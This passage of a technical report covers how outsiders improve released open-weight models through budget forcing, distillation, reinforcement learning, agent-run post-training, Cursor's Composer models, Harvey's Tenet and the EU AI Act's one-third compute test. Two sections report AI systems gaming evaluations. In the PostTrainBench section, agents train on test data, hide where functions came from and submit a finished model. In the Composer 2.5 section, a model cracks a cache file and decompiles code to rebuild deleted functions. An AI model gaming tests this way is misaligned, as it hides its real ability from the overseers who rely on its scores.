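| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview (closed) | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

With budget forcing, s1-32B solved 9 more problems than Qwen2.5 on the AIME, 45 more on MATH (competition maths) and 21 more on GPQA (graduate-level science). Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Budget forcing added two problems on the AIME, two on MATH and six on GPQA, which is too few to measure its effect precisely. Its effect also levels off, and after its reasoning has been extended about six times, the model tends to repeat itself.

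Simpler ways of controlling the length worked worse. The model couldn't keep to a token limit stated in the prompt because it can't reliably count its own tokens. When the team instead sampled answers until one came out at the right length, longer answers scored lower rather than higher. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that answers tend to be short when the model is on the right track from the start.

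Extra compute at inference does not explain the improvement by itself. When the team ran the original Qwen2.5 64 times on each question and took the most common answer, it still scored well below s1-32B. Outsiders could improve Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this much, even though Alibaba had already post-trained it, because that post-training had not included this technique.

### Learning from a stronger model

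s1-32B is a product of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Some forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires access to those probabilities. The s1 team used a simpler form that needs only the teacher's text. The student reads a question and the teacher's trace, predicts each token of the trace in turn, and training adjusts its weights towards what the teacher actually wrote. A closed model can therefore act as a teacher if its provider shows users its reasoning.

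The student's gain then depends on the teacher as well as on the released weights. Muennighoff and colleagues list the scores of several models with 32 billion parameters that learned from different teachers:

| Student | Examples | Teacher | AIME, teacher | AIME, student | GPQA, teacher | GPQA, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 56.7% | Not tested | 59.6% |
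| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-preview | 50.0% | 43.3% | 54.5% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 63.3% | 71.5% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% | 62.1% |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B, which had the stronger teacher, scored 20 points higher on the AIME. The two teams also prepared their data differently, so the teacher may not account for the whole gap. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team later switched teachers, replacing Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's to train s1.1. The share of traces with correct answers rose from 53.6% to 63.0%, and Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 the better model.

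An old release can thus improve each time a better teacher appears. But anyone who could run DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 already had a model that beat all of these students at maths and science. R1 needs a whole server, while a student of this size fits on one high-end gaming card when quantized to 4 bits. Distillation therefore raised public capability mainly for people with modest hardware, by moving some of R1's ability into a model they could run.

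How long outsiders can keep using this method also depends on the teacher model. Google can stop them from making new examples with Gemini by hiding its reasoning or refusing requests that look like data collection, but it can't take back the 1,000 traces published with s1. With an open-weight teacher such as R1, anyone with the hardware can keep producing new traces.

### Drawing out old abilities or teaching new ones

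Researchers disagree about what such a small amount of training does. Some think the model learned to reason during pretraining and fine-tuning only gets it to use that ability, while others think fine-tuning teaches it skills it lacked. If the first view is mostly right, a little training will improve old models, but only up to the limit of what they learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning teaches new skills, more data and compute could keep improving the same models.

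Muennighoff and colleagues favour the first view. Qwen2.5 had seen trillions of tokens in pretraining, including a great deal of reasoning, and they hypothesise that fine-tuning "just activates" it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the result as revealing that the ability was latent in the weights, but a benchmark gain cannot prove this. The activation hypothesis extends a claim from LIMA, a 2023 paper on instruction-following, that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them which style to answer in.

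If nearly half of the reasoning traces in the training data end in wrong answers, the model can't have learned mainly from their conclusions. It probably learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

The GPQA scores support the same conclusion. Bespoke-32B's teacher beat Sky-T1's by 17 points on these science questions, yet the students finished within 2 points of each other. Long reasoning helps a model use the physics and chemistry it has already learned, but a few thousand worked solutions, many of them in maths, can't add much new knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a study of 14 reasoning models, makes a related claim about longer thinking in its title.

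Evidence from coding agents is similar but weaker. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that two models solved 34.2% and 37.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before any post-training, and 49.4% and 74.0% after it. The pretrained models could already do parts of the job, and one of them, a Qwen model, edited code and ran tests in a large fraction of its attempts. They were weak at recovering from errors and finishing. However, the researchers ran the pretrained and post-trained models in different scaffolds, and they present the comparison as descriptive.

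*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that post-training draws out abilities the model already has. With reinforcement learning, a few thousand maths problems can now raise scores further than millions of worked examples used to, and so few problems should not be enough to teach a model maths from scratch. The essay still rejects LIMA's emphasis on style, because a pretrained model that practises maths with reinforcement learning also improves on other reasoning tests. That is a large change in what the model can do for a user, wherever the ability came from.

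The same essay also presents evidence that fine-tuning can teach. Models kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples from OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset, and a later paper that revisited LIMA's hypothesis found that post-training can teach new skills. The essay's reply is that most of the gain comes early in training. The table of students also gives some support to teaching. R1-Distill, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 9 points higher on the AIME and 4 points higher on GPQA than Bespoke-32B, which had the same teacher but only 17,000 examples. If fine-tuning only switched on an existing ability, the additional examples should have added very little. However, the s1 team gained almost nothing by going from 1,000 examples to 59,000, although those examples came from a weaker teacher.

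A better test of whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or draws out an existing one would be to sample the released model many times on each problem and see whether the fine-tuned model solves problems that the original never does, as Kim and colleagues did for scaffolds. The s1 team's vote over 64 attempts doesn't settle this, because a correct answer that appears 10 times loses to a wrong one that appears 20 times. Nobody can easily search trillions of pretraining tokens for a skill, and according to Interconnects it is safer to assume that the model has seen it. For small fine-tunes like s1, drawing out an existing skill seems the better explanation. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the model probably learns something new as well.

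### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Outsiders can also improve a model without a teacher's traces if a program can check the results. In July 2025, the Agentica team and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent (not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark on which Moonshot tested Kimi K3). They made it from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B could already reason at length, so the training added skill at repairing real software.

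Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives three scores on SWE-bench Verified:

- 42.2% with one attempt per problem.
- 59% with test-time scaling, which spends more compute on each problem to get a better final answer.
- 71.0% for at least one success in 16 attempts.

The first score is what a user gets from running the model once. The last is an upper limit that a developer fixing a new bug would rarely reach, because the tests that define a correct fix may not exist yet. If the 59% came from choosing among the same 16 attempts, then on 12% of the problems the model produced a correct solution that the selection method did not pick.

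The model's chance of success varied widely between problems. With a 42.2% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 16 attempts, but it solved only 71% and failed every attempt on the other 29%. Repeated attempts are therefore no substitute for a stronger model on the hardest problems.

The training's contribution to the 42.2% is less clear. The model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, credits 200 steps of reinforcement learning with an increase of about 20%. Qwen3-32B therefore started at around 22% if the increase is in percentage points, or around 35% if it is relative. Together AI and Agentica published the training data, code and logs, so others can repeat or continue the work.

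A newer model of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has since overtaken this result. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* reports that it scored 49.4% after its developer's own post-training. The scaffolds differ, but a user in late 2026 would probably do better with the newer model than with the improved old one. Later projects, such as the commercial coding model Composer 2, have applied reinforcement learning to released models on a much larger scale.

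### Leaving the work to AI agents

s1 and DeepSWE-Preview both needed skilled researchers. Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do such work alone. They gave each agent a pretrained open-weight model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. It could not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. A second AI checked for cheating, and an agent caught at it received the untrained model's score. The full test pairs four small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks in maths, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice.

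In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on a test of short programming problems, where the model initially scored 0%. Claude looked for public coding data, wrote a filter to remove functions that appear in the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file error that stopped the model from loading, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus up to $30 for the H100 GPU.

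The overall score is an average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own post-training had raised scores least. Later papers have since reported higher scores on the same seven benchmarks:

| Who did the post-training | Reported | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (pretrained models) | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| Nobody (pretrained models, with solved examples in the prompt) | March 2026 | 18.1% |
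| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | November 2026 | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | November 2026 | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | March 2026 | 51.1% |

The gain in March was smaller than it looks, because putting solved examples in the prompt was enough to raise the pretrained models to 18.1%. After ten hours of work, the best agent scored only 5 points higher. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because pretrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. On GPQA, the pretrained models scored 8.5%, below the 25% that guessing would give. Getting close to the developers' 50% would probably take distillation from stronger models or reinforcement learning. In March, nearly all the agents relied on ordinary fine-tuning, and only some of the Claude models tried reinforcement learning.

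Agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B only for function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other programs), and the resulting model scored 89% on a test of it. Google's own post-trained version, which was trained for many purposes at once, scores 67%. The public could already download the developers' finished models, so agents raised public capability only in cases like this, where someone has a narrow task and a way to score it.

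Cheating makes some of the scores harder to trust. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained models on the function-calling test itself, which its publishers had stored under the label "train". Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs for using test material, and once renamed functions in a way that hid their source. Kimi K2.5 gave up on fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs no credit, but they warn that their AI judge can miss cases.

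Scores rose quickly during 2026. The conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* reported 27.9% for the best agent, and by November *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's own system, running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached 39.0%. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, so the new system added about 7 points. The system draws training strategies from a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the process at a time, so that the agents can tell which change helped. It also switched strategies in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is under 3 points, and in March the scores of some agents varied by more than that between runs. The system beat the developers at function calling, 92.0% to 85.0%, but remained far behind them on the AIME, 11.4% to 29.2%, and on creative writing, 34.7% to 70.2%.

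Outsiders have also fine-tuned an open-weight model to post-train other models. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, recorded agents training models, kept only runs in which the trained model had closed more than half of the gap to the developer's version, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the 350 complete records that remained. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 36.6 to 45.6, and to 48.2 when they excluded the agents' poorer decisions from the training. These scores can be compared with each other, but not directly with the developers' 51.1%, because they used six tasks instead of seven. The improved model can post-train other open-weight models for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

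## Composer 2: a commercial coding model built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has put far more compute into another company's released model than the teams behind s1 and DeepSWE-Preview did. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model for its own product, without naming the base model in the launch post. After users found references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released earlier that year. Dataconomy quotes a co-founder, Aman Sanger, calling the failure to name the base model "a miss". Moonshot did not object. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models and sells training on them.

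The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes in unusual detail how the company turned a general open-weight model into a specialist product. Niklas Muennighoff, s1's first author, is among the contributors.

### Choosing the base model

Cursor compared three open-weight models on three tests of its own. FreshBench consists of factual programming questions, which the company wrote from cases where an earlier version of Composer had needed to look something up. In the state tracking test, the model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and the score is the number of characters it gets wrong. The third test measures how well the model predicts Cursor's private code. Its score is the sum of $-\ln p$ over all tokens in the files, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower total means better prediction.

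| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests but had much less programming knowledge. Cursor chose K2.5 for its overall results and its efficiency on the company's systems.

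Cursor ignored coding-agent benchmarks at this stage because it had found them less useful for predicting the final result. Reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's agent skills. GLM-5 would have looked like the better choice on those benchmarks. It beat K2.5 on all three that Cursor later reported, including by 12 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Cursor did not put GLM-5 through the same training, so nobody knows whether it would have made a better Composer. But if Cursor is right, a model's agent scores at release are a poor guide to how good a well-funded outside developer can make it.

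### Continued pretraining on code

Continued pretraining resumes the original developer's pretraining on narrower material. Cursor used a mix made up mostly of code. Moonshot had published K2.5 in its post-trained form, so Cursor was sending a model that already followed instructions back to an earlier stage of training. It did this in three phases:

1. Most of the compute went into passages of 32,000 tokens.
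2. A shorter phase extended the passages to 256,000 tokens, so that the model could work with large amounts of code at once.
3. A brief round of fine-tuning used examples of particular coding tasks.

Cursor wanted to add knowledge to the model before reinforcement learning, which mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows. The team tested whether the added knowledge would carry over in a smaller experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards at the end. Three copies of one small model are limited evidence, but the result agrees with the controlled experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where more pretraining data made later reinforcement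 learning more productive.

### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

In the reinforcement learning stage, the trainer scores a group of attempts at each task and adjusts the weights to make attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If four attempts at fixing a bug score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two are 0.5 above it and the last two are 0.5 below.

GRPO, a widely used version of this method, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. Cursor left this step out because it can make trivial differences look important. Suppose all four attempts fix the bug and differ only in style, with scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99. Each score differs from the average by 0.005, which is also the standard deviation, so the division gives 1. In the first group, dividing 0.5 by 0.5 also gives 1, so a small difference in style would count as much as the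 difference between a fix that works and one that doesn't.

Cursor also rewarded good coding style and penalised bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It added more rewards when new bad habits appeared. At one point the model began writing long chains of thought in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line.

A further penalty discourages wasted effort:

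$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, chosen here only for illustration, going from 0 to 1 unit of effort costs 0.83 and going from 9 to 10 costs 0.31. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks, while a long job pays little for one more step.

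Cursor's results also bear on whether fine-tuning teaches new skills or only brings out skills the model already had. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning just makes a model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find. If so, its average score should rise while its best score over several attempts stays flat. Both scores rose during Composer 2's training, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model was reaching new solutions. That is likely at this scale, but the rising scores don't prove it. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%, so the best-of-16 score would rise sharply even though the model could already solve the problem.

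### Why Cursor trained the model inside its own product

Cursor trained the model in the same scaffold its customers use. The model could read and edit files, run commands, search code by exact text or by meaning, and search the web. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and tools that depend on Cursor's production servers used a copy of those servers.

A model adapts to the tools it trained with, including their names, input formats and error messages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in several programming languages, K2.5 scored 73.0 in Moonshot's own tests but 65.1 in Cursor's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2 points when moved to Cursor's scaffold. Part of K2.5's drop may come from the instructions, since Cursor added little more to each problem than a request to solve it.

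Training in the scaffold also teaches the model when to use each tool. A model trained only with a command line has not learned when to search by meaning, even if the scaffold offers that tool. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from that. Cursor applied the final reward to these summaries as well as to the code, so the model learned what to keep. The company reports that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than prompting separately for a summary.

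K2.5 is a mixture of experts, and small rounding differences can make the training software choose different blocks of parameters from the ones that generated the text. The software would then be correcting a calculation that didn't produce that text. Cursor recorded the blocks used in each attempt and had the training software reuse them, except for implausible choices.

None of this measures how much the matching helped. That would take a second Composer, trained with generic tools and tested in Cursor's scaffold.

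### Gains over the base model

Cursor tested Composer 2 on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Among the other models tested in Cursor's scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored highest on all three.

| Benchmark | K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | K2.5 as reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 in Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not available | 61.3 | 63.9 |
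| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

In Cursor's scaffold, Composer 2 beats K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Against Moonshot's own figures for K2.5, the gain falls to 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor describes the two models' performance as similar. Anyone who could run K2.5 in Moonshot's set-up therefore already had about the same ability as Composer 2 on that kind of problem. Most of the 8.6-point gain may be Composer 2 recovering what K2.5 lost when it moved to unfamiliar tools.

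The largest gain came on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, partly because its tasks resemble the work that Cursor trained the model to do. In one task, an engineer complains in a sentence or two that a program reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded, and attaches the server logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a tool that translates the code into an older form, and this bug lets an error from one attempt carry over into the next. A typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long and needs 181 changed lines. Typical problems in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual have much longer descriptions but need only 7 to 10 changed lines. As released, an open-weight model has probably had less practice with vague requests that need large changes.

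Cursor also tracked the model's CursorBench scores during training, and anyone who makes many decisions while watching one score will tend to favour the ones that raise it. The tasks come from private code, so the model can't have memorised their solutions from public sources. Cursor contrasts this with SWE-bench Verified, whose results OpenAI stopped reporting after it found that leading models could reproduce some fixes from memory. But because CursorBench is private, nobody outside the company can check the result.

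The scale of each benchmark also explains some of the difference. In Cursor's scaffold, K2.5 and GPT-5.4 are 27.9 points apart on CursorBench, 19.2 on Terminal-Bench and 11.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 closed 91% of the gap on CursorBench, 75% on Terminal-Bench and 74% on SWE-bench Multilingual. By this measure, Composer 2 still improved most on the company's own benchmark, but by a much smaller margin than the raw points suggest.

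### How much of the compute was Cursor's

The fine-tuning methods in the 2023 survey typically used under 1% of the base model's training compute. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, wrote on 20 March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 came from the base and that the rest was Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports the same share.

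Moonshot's published figures allow a rough conversion into operations. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, K2.5 began as K2, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, plus 0.7 trillion in long passages. With 32 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter per token, that gives

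$$6 \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \times (3.1\times10^{13}) \approx 6\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cursor's share would then be about $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and the total about $2.4\times10^{25}$. These numbers could be well off. Robinson didn't say whether he was counting operations, machine hours or money, the estimate leaves out Moonshot's own post-training, and Cursor hasn't published how it split its compute between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

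Still, if Cursor's ratio is even roughly right, Composer 2 is a different kind of derivative from s1 or Toolformer, because Cursor used enough compute to repeat Moonshot's pretraining three times. Starting from K2.5 saved Cursor perhaps a quarter of the total compute. It also meant Cursor didn't need the expertise to pretrain a trillion-parameter model or have to run the failed experiments behind one. The case shows how far a rich company can take a released model, but it is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

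### Composer 2.5

Two months later, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 weights. Cursor says 85% of the model's total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which is about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model.

| | K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's compute, as a multiple of the base | 0 | About 3 | About 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
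| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1, a harder version | Not available | 52.2 | 63.2 |

Composer 2.5 scored another 6 to 8 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, and this time Moonshot's higher figures for K2.5 don't account for the gain. K2.5 evidently still had room for improvement in March. On the same version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2. The scores of 61.3 for Composer 2 and 63.2 for Composer 2.5 come from different versions, so they aren't directly comparable.

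Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes to the training. Late in the earlier training, Composer was solving most of its practice problems, so Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks, many of them harder. In some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. Cursor also added written feedback at the point where the model makes a mistake. For example, a call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward if it is one error among hundreds of correct calls. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, records how the reminder changes the model's next-token probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder.

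The harder tasks led to more elaborate cheating. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the outline of a function that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface to third-party software. Cursor caught these with monitoring agents. Any cheating they missed would have trained the model to exploit the tests as well as to write code, so practice scores alone aren't a reliable measure of how much it improved.

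*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an outside benchmark, Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65). Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14.

### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released a research preview of its model Tenet in August 2026, less than a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, the company worked with Fireworks AI and used a much lighter form of training than Cursor did. It skipped continued pretraining and trained LoRA tables, the small add-on tables of weights that QLoRA also uses, across the whole of K3. Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 accelerators for two months. That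 would cost over half a million dollars at the H100 rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, and the newer B300 probably costs more.

Harvey built about 1,750 practice cases from synthetic data, public legal data and material written by experts, and says it used no customer data. Each case contains a short request from a law firm partner, a folder of documents and a list of about 50 points the finished work must cover. Harvey used Kimi K2.6 to mark the attempts, after comparing it with stronger and more expensive judges. Unlike Cursor, Harvey scaled the scores by the spread within each group. It dealt with near-ties by having the judge mark those attempts again.

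| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), tasks meeting every criterion | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks meeting every criterion | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

The scores come from Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, which reports a cost per LAB task of $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3. LAB counts a task only if the work meets every criterion, so a modest improvement in quality can nearly double the number of finished tasks. If each task had 50 independent criteria, for example, the score would rise from 10.8% to 19.7% if the chance of meeting each one rose from about 95.7% to 96.8%. Real criteria aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. The two-point gain on LAB Contracts is smaller still, amounting to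 one task in a test set of 50.

By Harvey's account, training explains at most 6.5 points of Tenet's 15.2-point lead over K3 on APEX Agents. The 58.8% for K3 comes from the benchmark's owner, which ran K3 in its own scaffold, while Tenet ran in Harvey's. The original K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in Harvey's scaffold, so the change of scaffold accounts for the other 8.7 points. Redline Bench is better evidence that the training carried over to new settings, because Tenet ran there in the benchmark's standard scaffold, which was not used in its training.

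The LAB comparison has a similar problem. Harvey measured Tenet's score itself, with one extra tool, but took K3's from another organisation's runs. Set-ups matter a great deal on this benchmark. Moonshot's Kimi website reports that K3 scored 26.7% when Artificial Analysis ran LAB with its own scaffold and judge. That is higher than Tenet's 19.7% in Harvey's runs, although the two numbers can't be compared directly. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 0% in the same test. The public gained all of the improvement from K2.6 to K3 when Moonshot published K3, without any work by Harvey.

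Another of Harvey's experiments shows the effect of training inside a scaffold more clearly. Harvey and Baseten, another hosting company, used a scaffold for reviewing the documents of a company that is up for sale, in which a lead agent searches the files and delegates parts of the work to other agents. The open-weight GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria in this scaffold, against 43.8% for the best existing system. The new scaffold alone added little because the model had never learned to use it well. After fine-tuning on its own most thorough attempts, the model met 60.1%, largely because it learned to delegate more.

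### Private derivatives and the public floor

Cursor sells access to Composer 2.5 through its own product and has not published the weights of Composer 2 or Composer 2.5. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as proprietary. These models increase what Cursor, Harvey and their customers can do, but they don't raise the public capability floor, which counts only published models and methods. K2.5 with Cursor's scaffold scored 36.0 on CursorBench before Composer 2 existed, and would score the same today with the same files.

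Composer 2.5 is cheap, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, but customers' access depends on the provider, as with any closed model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). On 30 November the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor is also training a much larger successor from scratch, so it may stop using Kimi models. The K2.5 weights will still be available, but the public will have no right to the improvements Cursor made to them.

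Some of the benefit reaches the public. Cursor published its training recipe and some of the low-level code it wrote for Nvidia's hardware, but kept its data, practice tasks and benchmark private. Few groups have $10^{25}$ FLOP of compute available, so on the floor's budget curve, the recipe may help a large company or a government but does little for anyone else. Harvey has published the LAB benchmark, which other developers can use to measure their own legal models.

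Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an overview for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Thinking Machines Lab used K2.5 and other open-weight models to write examples for the first round of fine-tuning of its own open-weight model, Inkling. Wu also names two start-ups, Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain, that built their core coding products by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi models. There are probably more such companies than are publicly known. Under Kimi K2.5's licence, large commercial products are supposed to display its name, but outsiders learned that Composer 2 was built on it only because users noticed.

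### The European one-third test

Private derivatives also raise the question of who is legally responsible for them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

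Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary, sets out how the Commission uses compute to decide this. It assumes a significant change if

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3},$$

where each $C$ is training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission judges each case individually, so the ratio works as a presumption rather than a strict rule.

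Modifiers often can't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission uses a fixed number instead, $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for any other, so the thresholds become about $3.3\times10^{24}$ and $3.3\times10^{22}$. The guidelines also use the two fixed numbers to classify models. According to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model above $10^{23}$ FLOP that can generate text or images generally counts as general-purpose, and one above $10^{25}$ may count as a systemic risk.

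The table applies the test to K2.5, using Cursor's stated shares and the estimate of $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP for the base.

| Modification of K2.5 | Compute added (FLOP) | Ratio to the original | Presumed a new provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About $1.8\times10^{25}$ | 3 | Yes, at nine times the threshold |
| Composer 2.5 | About $3.4\times10^{25}$ | 5.7 | Yes, at 17 times the threshold |
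| Fine-tune costing 1% of the original compute | About $6\times10^{22}$ | 0.01 | No, at a thirty-third of the threshold |

The result for Composer 2 doesn't depend on the FLOP estimate, because Robinson gave a ratio. That ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of nine for Cursor to fall below the threshold. If the FLOP estimate is also about right, Composer 2's total exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP while K2.5's pretraining alone does not, so Cursor could also face the stricter duties for systemic risk.

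The result for the 1% fine-tune is less certain. Its maker can estimate K2.5's training compute from Moonshot's published figures, which puts the fine-tune far below the threshold. But if the maker could not be expected to estimate it, and K2.5 does not count as a systemic risk, the threshold drops to $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The fine-tune, at $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, would exceed that, so a developer who modifies a large model can have more duties if they know less about it.

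Tenet probably falls below the threshold. Moonshot would have spent about $10^{25}$ FLOP on pretraining K3 if it used as many tokens as for K2. To reach a third of that, Harvey's 150 accelerators would have had to run without pause for two months at about four times an H100's peak 16-bit speed, and training runs usually achieve well under their hardware's peak.

When a modifier becomes a provider, its duties on documentation, training data and copyright cover only what it added, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier has to meet all the duties that apply to such models. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply.

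The test is easy to apply, but it measures added compute rather than added capability. The fine-tuning behind s1 and the scaffolds that Yang and colleagues rewrote fall far below the one-third threshold, yet both greatly improved a released model. The Commission can look beyond the threshold, so it could still find a significant change in such cases, but it would have to notice them first. Successive modifiers could also each stay below the threshold indefinitely. If five companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, none would exceed a third, but together they would have added one and a half times the original.

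### How California counts fine-tuning

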